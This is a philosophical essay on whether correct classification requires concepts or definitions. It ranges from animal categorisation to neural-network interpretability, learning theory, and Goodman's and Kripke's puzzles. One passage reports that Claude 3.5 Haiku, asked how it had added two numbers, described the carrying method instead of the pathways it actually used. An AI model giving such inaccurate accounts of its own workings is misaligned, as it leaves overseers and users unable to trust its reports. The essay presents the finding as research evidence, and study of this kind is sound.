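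Any difference between Monets and Picassos, such as soft or hard edges, may be enough to sort them, including paintings the sorter hasn't seen before. Shortcuts like this often fail when there are more than two categories. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* describes a harder task, in which monkeys and people had to assign small pieces of paintings to four categories at once.

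For any bird rewarded on Monets, "painting by Monet" also applied to the same training pictures as "picture that brings grain". Anderson, Parra and colleagues (2020) recorded pigeons' brain activity while the birds sorted the two painters' work (*Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation*). In an area that resembles the mammalian prefrontal cortex, activity reflected which pictures were rewarded. The birds may have grouped the paintings in other ways too, but pecking at a new Renoir is consistent with merely expecting grain.

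Similar performance by people does not settle the matter either. Watanabe (2001), in *Van Gogh, Chagall and pigeons*, gave people a version of the pigeons' task. They generalised to new paintings and did worse as he broke the images into coarser mosaics. He took this to show that the two species have comparable visual abilities. But the people presumably knew what a painting was, and their scores may not have depended on that knowledge.

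### What a correct sorter might lack

Robert Brandom, building on Wilfrid Sellars, imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things and nothing else. It might be as reliable as any person. Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it does not treat its remark as a reason for anything or as needing a reason. It does not conclude that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green. Requiring such inferences also excludes the vet, who draws no conclusions about how an animal cleans its blood. The requirement can therefore separate two concepts that apply to the same animals.

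If drawing inferences means giving and asking for reasons in a shared language, the requirement excludes babies and all animals. That seems too strict, since a dog that smells a fox and expects it to run is doing something very like drawing a conclusion. A looser version would count the dog's expectation as an inference. But then the parrot could meet the requirement by being trained to add "That's coloured", and it is hard to see why adding a second trained response would show that it grasps the concept.

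Fodor objects that nobody can say which inferences matter. If they all do, two people who disagree about anything to do with trees have different concepts of a tree, and so are not really disagreeing. If only some do, there must be a principle for choosing them. The obvious principle is that they hold in virtue of meaning, but this relies on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Fodor also argues that nobody could acquire the concept "and" by learning that "p and q" is true when p is true and q is true, because understanding that rule already requires the concept. *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* answers this second point with a computational account, on which a mind might pass from "p and q" to "p" because of how it works, without ever stating the rule to itself.

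#### Recombination

Gareth Evans (1982) held that anyone who has a concept must be able to use it in new combinations, a requirement he called the generality constraint. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) gives the example of someone who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving. She must be able to think that Anji loves Bryce, that Bryce loves Anji, and the same of any other individuals she can think about. Some very accurate sorting doesn't meet this requirement. English speakers routinely hear the difference between "r" and "l", but Shea points out that hearing an "r" doesn't require any representation of it that the hearer could use in deliberate thought.

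The constraint is difficult to meet for animals that can combine their thoughts only in limited ways. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in which a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems to combine two individuals with two roles. But it may be unable to combine "threat" with everything else it can recognise, and a strict reading of Evans would then deny it the concept. Camp's proposal requires less recombination but adds that the animal must be able to represent things it is not currently facing, as animals do when they find new routes to distant places.

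Recombining symbols isn't enough either, since a program that shuffles names and verbs will eventually produce "Bryce loves Anji". To exclude the program, one has to say that it produces sentences without thinking the thoughts, but the constraint was supposed to help explain that difference.

#### Alex and the net of contrasts

Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex could do more than Brandom's. When she showed him two objects and asked what was the same or different about them, he could answer with the respect, such as colour or shape. According to Boge, he could also do this with objects and colours he had not met in earlier tests. The right answer for the same pair can change with the question, so he couldn't have succeeded by attaching a single response to each sight.

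Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007) used Alex to argue that a creature can have one concept only if it has several, linked in a "minimal semantic net". To have the concept of red, it needs a concept of some contrasting colour, such as green, and two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as round and square. It must be able to combine either colour with either shape, but not red with green or round with square. Newen and Bartels also require some abstraction, so recognising birds by their beaks would not be enough to have the concept of a bird.

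Newen and Bartels's proposal allows an animal without much language to have concepts, which is an advantage over Brandom's. It is less suitable for concepts that have no natural contrast, such as "thing", which at least some people seem to grasp. The net also doesn't distinguish red from a property that always accompanies it, such as reflecting light in a certain way. Newen and Bartels attribute the net to an animal if doing so is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour. A simpler explanation that worked as well would therefore weaken the case that the animal has concepts.

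#### Noticing mistakes

Some ants carry their dead out of the nest. They respond to oleic acid, which corpses give off. If an experimenter daubs it on a live ant, her nestmates will carry her out too. In an undisturbed nest, "dead" and "smelling of oleic acid" apply to almost the same ants, so the method usually works. But the ants carrying a live nestmate don't treat her struggling as a sign of a mistake.

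Colin Allen and Marc Hauser argued in 1991 that, to have a concept like this, an animal needs a representation that is not tied to the features by which it recognises instances. An animal with such a representation could find that something has the usual smell but isn't dead. Allen later developed the idea into a test. The animal must tell some Xs from other things, detect some of its own sorting errors, and learn from them to sort better.

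The ants fail this test. Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons did learn from pecks that brought no grain, but that doesn't show that a bird regarded an earlier peck as a mistake about whether the picture contained a person. It may just have learned that pecking at that picture brings no grain.

By this test, Putnam also seems not to grasp the concept of an elm, and Burge's patient seems not to grasp the concept of arthritis, because neither would have noticed his mistakes without help. A defender could relax the test to include anyone who accepts correction from others, but would then have to explain why a pigeon that stops pecking when no grain comes is not accepting correction too.

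### Block's table of answers

Ned Block (1981) described a machine that could pass any of these tests in conversation without applying any rules about the subject. Its programmers list every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and keep those in which the second party's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. If the judge asks whether red things are coloured, or whether the last answer was a mistake, a sensible reply is already stored.

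Block thought that this machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the only intelligence it showed was its programmers'. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to give sensible replies. The machine has that ability for an hour at a time, but it answers "What is 7 + 5?" and "What is 8 + 5?" from unrelated entries.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers a table with one reply for each possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Nobody could build this table, because it would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and take up about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those conversations would be gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, the table would still need 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

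The table's size affects what a tester may infer, because sensible replies over a long conversation are strong evidence that the speaker isn't using such a table. But it is no objection to Block if the question is what intelligence or understanding consists in. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate this difference between what indicates understanding and what understanding is. They imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a list of past observations, and the other calculates it from Newton's laws. In their example, the first gets 83 per cent of the test answers right and the second 76 per cent, because its formula ignores air resistance.

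Anyone who identifies understanding with test performance has to say that the list understands falling objects better than the formula does. Someone who treats performance as evidence of understanding can prefer the formula, since it represents how distance depends on time and the list doesn't. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these views. At least for anyone who shares the intuition about the formula, the example favours the grasp claim, because the system with the better score seems to have the poorer grasp.

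### A fixed rule behind unlimited answers

Choi proposes to distinguish a rule from a list by comparing a system's size with what it can produce. Let *C* be the length in bits of a complete description of the system, and *N* the number of independent outputs it can give, meaning those that nobody could predict from one another. Choi calls (log *N*)/*C* the system's "intelligence density". A system memorises if it needs a longer description for every new output, and it "knows" its domain if *C* stays fixed while *N* grows without limit.

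Multiplication shows the difference. A list of products needs a new entry for each new pair of numbers. The method children learn at school needs only a ten-by-ten table and some rules for carrying, which Choi puts at about 800 bits, and it works for numbers of any length, given enough paper. A tester can tell which one a system is using without inspecting its internals, because a list fails on the first question outside its stored range.

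Choi applies this to knowing and leaves understanding for separate treatment, but others use similar ideas to explain understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding as having a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of a domain and helps predict and compress data about that domain. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) requires an internal model that tracks relations in its target and that the system can use to make predictions.

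Choi's definition has some odd consequences. A program that adds numbers of any length counts as knowing addition, but a circuit that adds two numbers of a fixed length does not, because a circuit for numbers twice as long needs about twice as many gates. Yet a simple adding circuit repeats the same carrying step at every digit, just as the program does. The main difference is that the circuit repeats the step across its hardware, while the program repeats it over time.

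Outputs alone also can't show that *C* is fixed, since a longer list would have passed the same test. The tester needs a rough estimate of how much the system could have stored. Such an estimate is often easy to make, and it rules out Block's table.

Coextensive concepts, which apply to exactly the same things, pose a more basic difficulty. One short program can print the square numbers by multiplying each integer by itself, and another can print them by adding up successive odd numbers. Their outputs never differ, and both programs stay the same length however many squares they print, so both count as knowing the squares under Choi's definition. To find out which program is running, a tester would have to read the code or ask for something other than squares, such as the intermediate steps.

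## Whether trained neural networks have the concepts they sort by

The code of a short program that prints squares is easy to read, but a neural network, the kind of formula behind most current classifiers, is much harder. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. Engineers can print out every weight, but these millions of numbers don't show whether the network counts corners or sides, let alone whether it has the concept of a triangle.

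### Concepts as abilities

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, deliberately sets an undemanding standard for having a concept. It requires certain abilities, but not consciousness or mental states. A network can be shown to have the extension of "cat" if its activations follow one pattern for cats and another for everything else. To have the meaning as well, it must represent some of the inferences that connect cats with other things, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. The people who labelled the training photographs knew all this, but their labels convey only part of the extension.

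Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn some of the meaning anyway. David Bau and colleagues examined a network that classified scenes and found that it had developed a unit for aeroplanes while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. The unit helps the network recognise both kinds of scene, so the network has linked aeroplanes to airfields and hangars.

But someone has to decide that the unit is for aeroplanes, based on a limited set of pictures. Räz points out that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. He compares this to Quine's argument that a speaker's use of a word leaves open what it refers to. He concludes that current ways of finding concepts in networks are unreliable, and that this should make people cautious because his account is already undemanding.

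Räz's account also makes it hard to say when two networks share a concept. He suggests that what a network represents depends on everything else it has to learn, and compares networks to languages with different numbers of colour words. In a language with more colour words, the boundaries of all the colours are different. Similarly, adding cows to the training data might change how a network represents cats, even if it still sorts cats as before. If every such change produced a new concept, hardly any two networks would share one. Räz avoids this by requiring only some inferences, but he doesn't specify which, and Fodor would ask how anyone could choose them.

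### Concept proxies

Boge relies on similar evidence but denies that networks have concepts. He thinks they have "functional concept proxies", which can stand in for concepts in some tasks but not all.

Boge defines a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks *T*. It is something in a network that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in *T*, but fails to do so in at least one task outside *T*. He takes a concept to be a fairly stable but revisable mental representation that explains how a person or animal succeeds at things like recognising objects and drawing inferences.

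Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures. They found units that were active where trees appeared. The more of these units' activations they set to zero, the fewer trees the network generated. The units therefore helped to cause the trees in the pictures, as a person's concept of a tree helps to cause her drawing of one.

A network can also develop proxies for quantities it was never given. Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's later positions from its earlier ones, and made all the information pass through three units. After training, one unit's activity varied with the strength of the damping, another's varied with the strength of the force pulling the pendulum back, and the third was barely active. Physicists use the same two quantities to describe the motion.

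Boge argues against calling these concepts, partly because concepts can keep growing. A student may start a course on epigenetics knowing only that it sounds like genetics, and gradually connect it with diabetes, antibiotics and much else. Boge doubts that training a network to reduce one fixed measure of error can produce anything so open-ended.

Boge also points to strange mistakes. Some units in the picture generator produced greyish-violet smudges, which Bau and colleagues removed by switching those units off. Nobody who understood bedrooms would connect beds with smudges, so Boge thinks the network had only learned which patterns of pixels occur together. Classifiers make strange mistakes too. When researchers added noise too faint for people to notice to a picture of a panda, a network changed its label from panda to gibbon and became more confident.

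Boge finds it contrived to reply that such networks do have concepts, but ones that are alien to us. If a police officer let a fugitive walk past because the fugitive was wearing a little make-up, we would think something was wrong with the officer, not that the officer had alien concepts.

The comparison assumes that the noise is as irrelevant as make-up. According to a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Boge cites, networks are vulnerable to such noise because they respond to patterns that people don't notice but that help to classify new pictures. If so, the network may be using a real difference between pictures of pandas and pictures of gibbons. That would make the talk of alien concepts less contrived, though it would not give the network our concept of a panda.

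The smudges are weaker evidence, because someone who draws hands badly may still know what a hand is. Boge's argument about growth is also less convincing for more recent systems than for image classifiers. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers gave the language model GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used the words in suitable sentences. It had connected a new word with familiar ones without further training, though only while the definition stayed in its input. Boge himself expected systems with several kinds of input to make it easier to defend the claim that networks have concepts.

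Failing at some tasks doesn't by itself show that a network has proxies rather than concepts, since Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis and still misapplies it. Boge's argument therefore depends on how networks fail. He also worries that a successful network might develop a proxy for a feature that no scientist has a concept for, and make excellent predictions that nobody can understand.

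### What a system is for

GPT-3 raises a different problem from image classifiers because it learned only from text. It had never encountered a rash, so it is unclear how it could have the concept of one.

One answer comes from theories that Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, which hold that something represents a state of affairs if its function is to carry information about that state. A fuel gauge represents the amount of fuel because its designers put it there to keep the driver informed.

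Suppose engineers build a chatbot to question patients and recommend treatment. To do this well, it has to keep a record of details such as where the patient's rash is and whether it has spread. Its advice will usually be good if this record is accurate and bad if it isn't. The record is therefore about rashes, even though the chatbot receives only text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, by contrast, to predict the next word, which seems to require only information about words. On this view, GPT-3 can represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

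To have concepts, the chatbot must also meet Evans's generality constraint, for example by being able to record a red ankle if it can record a swollen ankle and a red elbow. A defender of this view can then use Burge's account of deference to explain how the chatbot could share our concepts. Suppose it calls a mark from a felt-tip pen a tattoo, and a patient corrects it. If it changes how it uses the word, it defers to the patient much as Burge's patient defers to his doctor. It has never had a headache, but people can have concepts they understand incompletely. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, learned English and wrote books in it, although unlike a chatbot she could touch the things she wrote about.

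GPT-3's ability to answer factual questions doesn't necessarily count against this view. It got 64.3 per cent right in one trivia test without seeing any sample questions, but to say who was king before John, it may only need to represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. People later used GPT-3 to answer questions, but this doesn't change what its makers trained it to do, just as opening paint tins with a screwdriver doesn't change what screwdrivers are for.

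This reply relies on a hasty inference from GPT-3's function to the information it uses. A reader can better predict the last page of a detective story if she works out who committed the murder. Likewise, a system might predict words by representing the things they are about, and we can only find out whether it does by studying how it works. The distinction between chatbots and text predictors has also become less clear, because developers now routinely train text predictors further, using people's ratings of their answers or checks on whether the answers are correct. After this training, the text predictors' functions seem to include more than continuing a text.

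### Content from history and surroundings

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look outside the network for what its output means. In their example, a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because a network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The bank can show her every calculation, but none of them explains why the number is about credit rather than, say, politics. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to classify people by political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever explain the score's meaning by its causal history, in which programmers trained the network to match scores that human assessors had given. Their theory adapts Kripke's work on how words refer, leaving out what applies only to human speakers.

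If they are right, a network's output can be about credit risk or stop signs even if the network contains no defining condition for either, just as people in 1750 could talk about water without knowing its formula.

Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that nobody needs to ask what a network's output means. Suppose a device blinks when someone shows it a photograph of a stop sign. If the device is reliable, people can treat a blink as evidence of a stop sign, as they treat smoke as evidence of fire.

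Cappelen and Dever reply that it is unclear why the device should count as a stop sign detector. Training shows only that it responds to some property, *S*, which most of the training photographs of stop signs have and most of the others lack. *S* may be too complicated for anyone to describe. Two networks trained on the same photographs can sort new ones slightly differently, so they must be responding to different properties. A few pieces of coloured tape can make a photograph of a stop sign lose *S*. If the device detects only *S*, it makes no mistake when it fails to blink at that photograph. Calling this a mistake, they argue, assumes that the device is supposed to detect stop signs.

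That is true, but the assumption may concern only the people who use the device. A driver who bought it to find stop signs can complain that it missed one, just as she can complain that a clock is slow without thinking that the clock has a concept of time.

History also seems to provide content too easily. If engineers stop the training after a few minutes, the device is still guessing, but its output already has much the same history as a finished detector's, including the same purpose and some of the same labels. If that history is enough to make its blinks about stop signs, they can be so even when the device can hardly recognise one. This is like Putnam's use of "elm", and it suggests that we can infer little about how well a system understands something from the fact that its output is about it.

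Cappelen and Dever also suggest that machines could be among the experts who determine what words mean. For example, doctors might come to defer to a machine about what counts as arthritis. But the machine could not then get its concept of arthritis simply by deferring to those doctors, just as botanists could not get their concept of an elm simply by deferring to people who defer to them.

### Whether networks are purely extensional

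A more sweeping objection is that large language models can't handle sentences in which expressions with the same extension aren't interchangeable. "3 + 2" and "the number of UN countries with veto power" both stand for 5, but only the number of countries could change. Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, argues that the models can't handle such differences because their neural networks are "purely extensional".

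Saba gave a model short passages and asked what followed from them. When a passage stated that Mary had taught her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16, the model accepted that she had taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. It also treated "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" as interchangeable in a passage about what Mary had told her friends.

The model was clearly wrong about the square root, since the boy may never have heard of square roots, but it was less clearly wrong about Madrid. If Mary told her friends something about Madrid, then in an ordinary sense she told them something about the capital of Spain, even if she doesn't know that Madrid is the capital. Philosophers call this the *de re* reading, as opposed to the *de dicto* reading, which describes the city only as Mary thinks of it. Saba lists this distinction among the tests he had yet to complete.

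His examples show mistakes by models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may not make them. A newer model that gets his examples right may have seen them in its training data, so a fair test would need new examples. It should also include cases where the replacement is correct. For example, if Plato met Aristotle, he met Alexander the Great's future tutor, and a model that rejected every replacement would get this wrong.

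Saba's claim about architecture seems to be mistaken, whatever current models do with the examples. A language model's input consists of expressions, not the things they stand for. "16" and "√256" are different inputs, so a network can respond to them differently, and it has to learn that they stand for the same number. In one of Saba's own examples, "2 × (3 + 4)" and "6 + 8" both come to 14, but the first contains two operations and the second only one. A small network could learn to count the operations.

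It is still partly right to describe training as extensional, because two networks with the same outputs on the training examples have the same error, however they compute those outputs. But each network does compute its outputs in a particular way.

Shea (2021) gives a better argument about architecture in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. A basic network learns many separate connections between inputs and outputs, and the right response to a picture of a train is a poor guide to the right response to a picture of a cherry. People can also reason by general principles, such as concluding "this is a B" from "all As are Bs" and "this is an A", whatever A and B are. Shea thinks that human concepts link these two kinds of processing. Someone who recognises a dog by sight can then reason about it in ways that would work equally well for anything else.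 But he also describes networks with a separate memory that combine the two kinds, so not every neural network has this limitation of basic networks.

### Understanding in fragments

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, David Freeborn argues that networks often understand the things they make predictions about, but only in a fragmented way. In his account, understanding requires an internal model that does more than memorise examples. It also requires fixed procedures that connect this model with the world, such as those that turn a scene into pixels and a score into a verdict. Understanding therefore often belongs to the whole system and not to the network alone.

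Freeborn distinguishes learning from memorising partly by how much a system compresses its data. Let *L*(*H*) be the length in bits of a description of a rule *H*, and *L*(*D*|*H*) the length of whatever one must add to recover the data *D* from it. The rule compresses the data if *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*) is less than *L*(*D*), the length of a plain list. For example, a list that labels each number from 0 to 999 "square" or "not square" takes 1,000 bits. The rule "an integer times itself" recovers the whole list, so the total is just the length of the rule. The rule that no square ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8 labels 400 of the numbers and leaves 600 bits to add. If stating that rule takes 50 bits, the total is 650 bits. So someone who knows only about last digits has also compressed the data, though by less, which fits Freeborn's view that understanding comes in degrees.

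A shortcut such as grass in photographs of dogs can also compress the training data. Freeborn therefore adds that predictions should stay much the same when someone changes irrelevant features, such as a photograph's background. He accepts that relevance depends on the property in question and on people's interests. Whoever runs this test must already know that grass is not part of being a dog, but that is much less than knowing a full definition.

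Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that networks typically learn many rules that work locally and seldom unify them into a few general principles. The quantities inside the network also often don't match those people would use to describe the subject. Gary Marcus, for example, trained a small network to return whatever number it was given, using only even numbers. It did well on nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. In other cases networks generalise surprisingly well. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks large enough to memorise random labels could still classify new images well after training on the correct labels.

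The hypothesis explains how the same network can succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. But almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit it, unless researchers can predict where the failures will occur. Freeborn also holds networks to an ideal of scientific understanding, such as deriving the orbits of the planets from a law of gravity. By that standard, most people's understanding of most subjects is fragmented too.

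Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for signs of understanding in how models work internally. They credit a model with conceptual understanding if it has an internal feature that connects the different ways something can appear. To understand the state of the world, the model must link such features in ways that reflect facts, and update them as things change. A model has what they call principled understanding when it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a single procedure that connects them. For instance, a network trained on sums may first memorise the answers and later develop a method that also works for sums it has not seen.

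Models can use several mechanisms side by side where a person would expect one. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 using one pathway that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its explanation described the school method of carrying the one instead of the method it had used.

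A sceptic can object, as Räz does about aeroplanes, that researchers decide what an internal feature stands for. Changing the feature and observing the effects partly answers this objection. When Bau and colleagues switched off the tree units, trees disappeared from the pictures, so the units were not just a pattern the researchers read into the network. But the experiment doesn't show that the network represented trees as trees.

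### Disagreements about networks and about concepts

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly how a network worked. Suppose researchers established that the aeroplane unit responds to aeroplanes and not to shiny tubes, and that it raises the scores for "airfield" and "hangar". On Räz's account, the network would have at least part of the concept of an aeroplane. Boge could accept these findings and still call the unit a proxy, because the network can't connect aeroplanes with passengers or flying. Räz and Boge would disagree about how many connections a concept needs, and no further experiment on the network could settle that.

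The same unit is a difficult case for anyone who explains content by history. The people who labelled the scenes wrote "hangar" and "airfield", but not "aeroplane", so the labels don't explain why the unit is about aeroplanes. A theory based on function can explain this, since responding to aeroplanes helped the network recognise hangars and training strengthened the unit for that reason. Choosing between these theories again partly means deciding what it takes for something to have content.

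Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test whether a model replaces "16" with "√256" where it shouldn't, whether it can use a new word, and whether its method still works on unfamiliar sums. It is harder to find out whether a text predictor uses information about kings or only about sentences that mention kings, but that is also a factual question. Suppose a model answers correctly about every pair of kings in its training text. If researchers then alter the part that seems to record who succeeded John, and the model's answers about other reigns change to fit, that would be evidence that it uses more than a list of common sentences.

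## When correct sorting can be trusted on new cases

Someone who uses a classifier may not care whether it represents kings or aeroplanes, as long as its next answer is right. According to the trust claim, she can't count on that until somebody knows the defining conditions. We can test this claim with learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how well rules learned from examples work on new cases.

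### What examples can guarantee

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) wanted to explain how people and machines pick up skills that nobody can spell out, such as recognising tables. In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) presents Valiant's framework in its now usual form, where a concept is a subset of the possible cases. In this framework, "triangular" and "trilateral" are the same concept because they pick out the same subset.

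Cases turn up at random, with fixed frequencies that the learner doesn't know, and each comes with a correct label. The learner picks a rule from a set *H* of candidates. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new case drawn with the same frequencies. The learner wants an error of at most ε, and accepts a small probability δ of missing that target because of an unlucky sample. Servedio credits Blumer and colleagues (1987) with the following bound on the number of examples, *m*, which assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates.

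1. Call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It labels *m* independent examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
3. There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is less than |*H*|e^(−ε*m*).
4. This is at most δ if *m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

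With that many examples, a learner can choose any rule that fits them all and be fairly sure it isn't bad.

Suppose a mushroom buyer records ten yes-or-no features of each mushroom, such as whether the cap is red. Her candidate rules are conjunctions, such as "red cap and no ring on the stem". Each can require, forbid or ignore any feature, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 280 examples. With twenty features there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, but she needs only 500 examples.

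Servedio describes a simple way to find a conjunction that fits the sample. The buyer starts with a list that both requires and forbids every feature. Each time she sees a mushroom of the right kind, she crosses out the conditions it fails. She ends up with a list of conditions, much like a definition on the classical view. The bound implies that this list will seldom mislead her, but it may still be the wrong definition. If all the right mushrooms in her sample grew under birches, and that was one of her features, "grows under a birch" stays on the list whether or not it is part of the definition.

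She does need to know that some conjunction of her features fits the concept. Without that restriction, every set of feature combinations is a candidate. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates. The bound then rises to 14,256 examples, far more than the 1,024 different mushrooms she could describe. She can learn from a small sample only because she has ruled out most of the candidates in advance.

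Testing a finished rule doesn't require even that much knowledge. Suppose an engineer tries a classifier on 299 new random cases and it makes no mistakes. If its error rate were 1 per cent or more, this would happen with probability at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. She doesn't need to know how the classifier works or what defines the category. (The general bound with a single candidate gives 300, because e^(−ε*m*) slightly overstates the probability.)

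But she must not use the test cases to choose the classifier. If she tries 1,000 classifiers on the same cases and keeps one that makes no mistakes, all 1,000 count as candidates, and the bound rises to 991 cases.

For large neural networks, engineers usually rely on a test of this kind. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 444 million training examples, which is useless to someone who has fifty thousand. The test still takes 299 cases, however large the network is.

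Both results depend on correct labels. A defender of the priority of definition could ask how the labellers know which mushrooms are which. They might use a genetic test or be experienced foragers who have never defined the species. If the foragers make mistakes, the engineer has measured how often the classifier agrees with them, not how often it is right.

### New cases from the same source

The most important condition is that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Servedio compares a learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah. That knowledge may be no use in a rain forest.

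Valiant sees this restriction as a point about concepts in general. He imagines a robot that can recognise elephants and teaches other robots by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears. The robots need to agree only about natural inputs, the kinds of case that actually occur. He concludes that a learnable concept is "nothing more than a short program that distinguishes some natural inputs from some others", and that thought experiments about unnatural cases may be meaningless. That would include Carnap's question to Karl about horned horses.

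But what counts as natural can change. Suppose a workshop handles only square and oblong tiles. All of them have right angles, so the rule "equal sides" identifies the squares perfectly. The foreman tests it on 299 random tiles and finds no mistakes. Then the supplier adds rhombuses without right angles, which soon make up a fifth of the tiles. The rule classifies every rhombus as a square, so its error rate is now 20 per cent. The foreman's test was sound, but it covered only the old mixture of tiles.

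If no kind of case becomes more than *c* times as common as before, the error rate can't rise to more than *c* times its old value, since each kind of mistake becomes at most *c* times as common. For example, an error rate below 1 per cent will stay below 5 per cent if no kind of case becomes more than five times as common. This limit doesn't apply to the rhombuses, because they went from never appearing to making up a fifth of the tiles.

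The full definition, "equal sides and right angles", is correct for every four-sided tile, whatever the mixture. This is the best argument for the trust claim, because knowing the defining conditions lets the foreman trust the sorting even when he has no idea what tiles will arrive next. But he could also trust "equal sides" without knowing the definition, if he had good reason to think the supplier would keep sending the same kinds of tile.

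Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, calls a rule like "equal sides" a "distinction", meaning that it separates members of a category from everything else in a given environment but may not do so elsewhere. He imagines someone who has seen only small black dogs, and no other small black objects. In that environment, "small and black" picks out the dogs perfectly. Elsewhere, the rule includes small black rocks and excludes white poodles. The person would probably still recognise a poodle as a dog.

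Armstrong also uses the story that Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds, then added "with broad flat nails" when Diogenes brought him a plucked chicken. Like the philosophers who accepted Gettier's counterexamples, Plato must have judged the case by something other than his stated rule.

Armstrong assumes that examples have a natural extension to new environments, though he admits that there may be several. Which one a person arrives at can depend on the order in which she meets new cases. A person who knows only small black dogs may next come across wolves and Saint Bernards, and widen "dog" to cover both. When she later meets the rest of the animal kingdom, she may keep dogs and wolves in one category. If she had met all the animals at once, she might have excluded wolves.

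### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman asked in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* why any extension should count as the natural one. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they give different predictions for emeralds first examined in 2050 or later.

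Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in it by arguing that this depends on which words one starts with. Something is "bleen" if it is examined before 2050 and is blue, or if it is not examined before then and is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", and would think that "green" was the word with a date in it.

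Goodman answered that people should prefer predicates that are better "entrenched", meaning those they have used more often in past predictions. This describes fairly well what people do, but it is a less satisfying reason to expect emeralds to stay green. A newly built network also has no past predictions of its own.

Learning theory doesn't solve Goodman's problem. If an engineer draws test emeralds at random from those examined before 2050, both the "green" rule and the "grue" rule will pass. To trust either rule later, she has to predict that the distribution will stay the same in the relevant respect, and past evidence supports that prediction only for someone who already prefers "green" to "grue". The foreman relied on the same kind of prediction about his tiles, and he was wrong.

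Saul Kripke used a similar example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines *x* "quus" *y* as *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both plus and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that she had always meant quus by "plus", so she should have said 5 to be consistent. Kripke asks what fact about her past makes the sceptic wrong.

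Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke's is about which rule a person was already following. Part of Kripke's question is easy to answer for a trained network, because its frozen weights determine its output for every input unless the hardware fails. But the weights don't determine which outputs are mistakes. Someone has to say what the network is supposed to do, as with Cappelen and Dever's stop sign detector.

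### Networks that learned the wrong rule

This problem also arises in engineering, without strange predicates. Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many examples in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020). In one, a small network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but swapping the positions of the stars and moons revealed that it had learned where each shape appeared instead of what it looked like.

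A network built to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse on scans from a new hospital. It could tell which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal marker that staff had placed in the picture. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so identifying the hospital was useful for predicting pneumonia in scans from the original hospitals.

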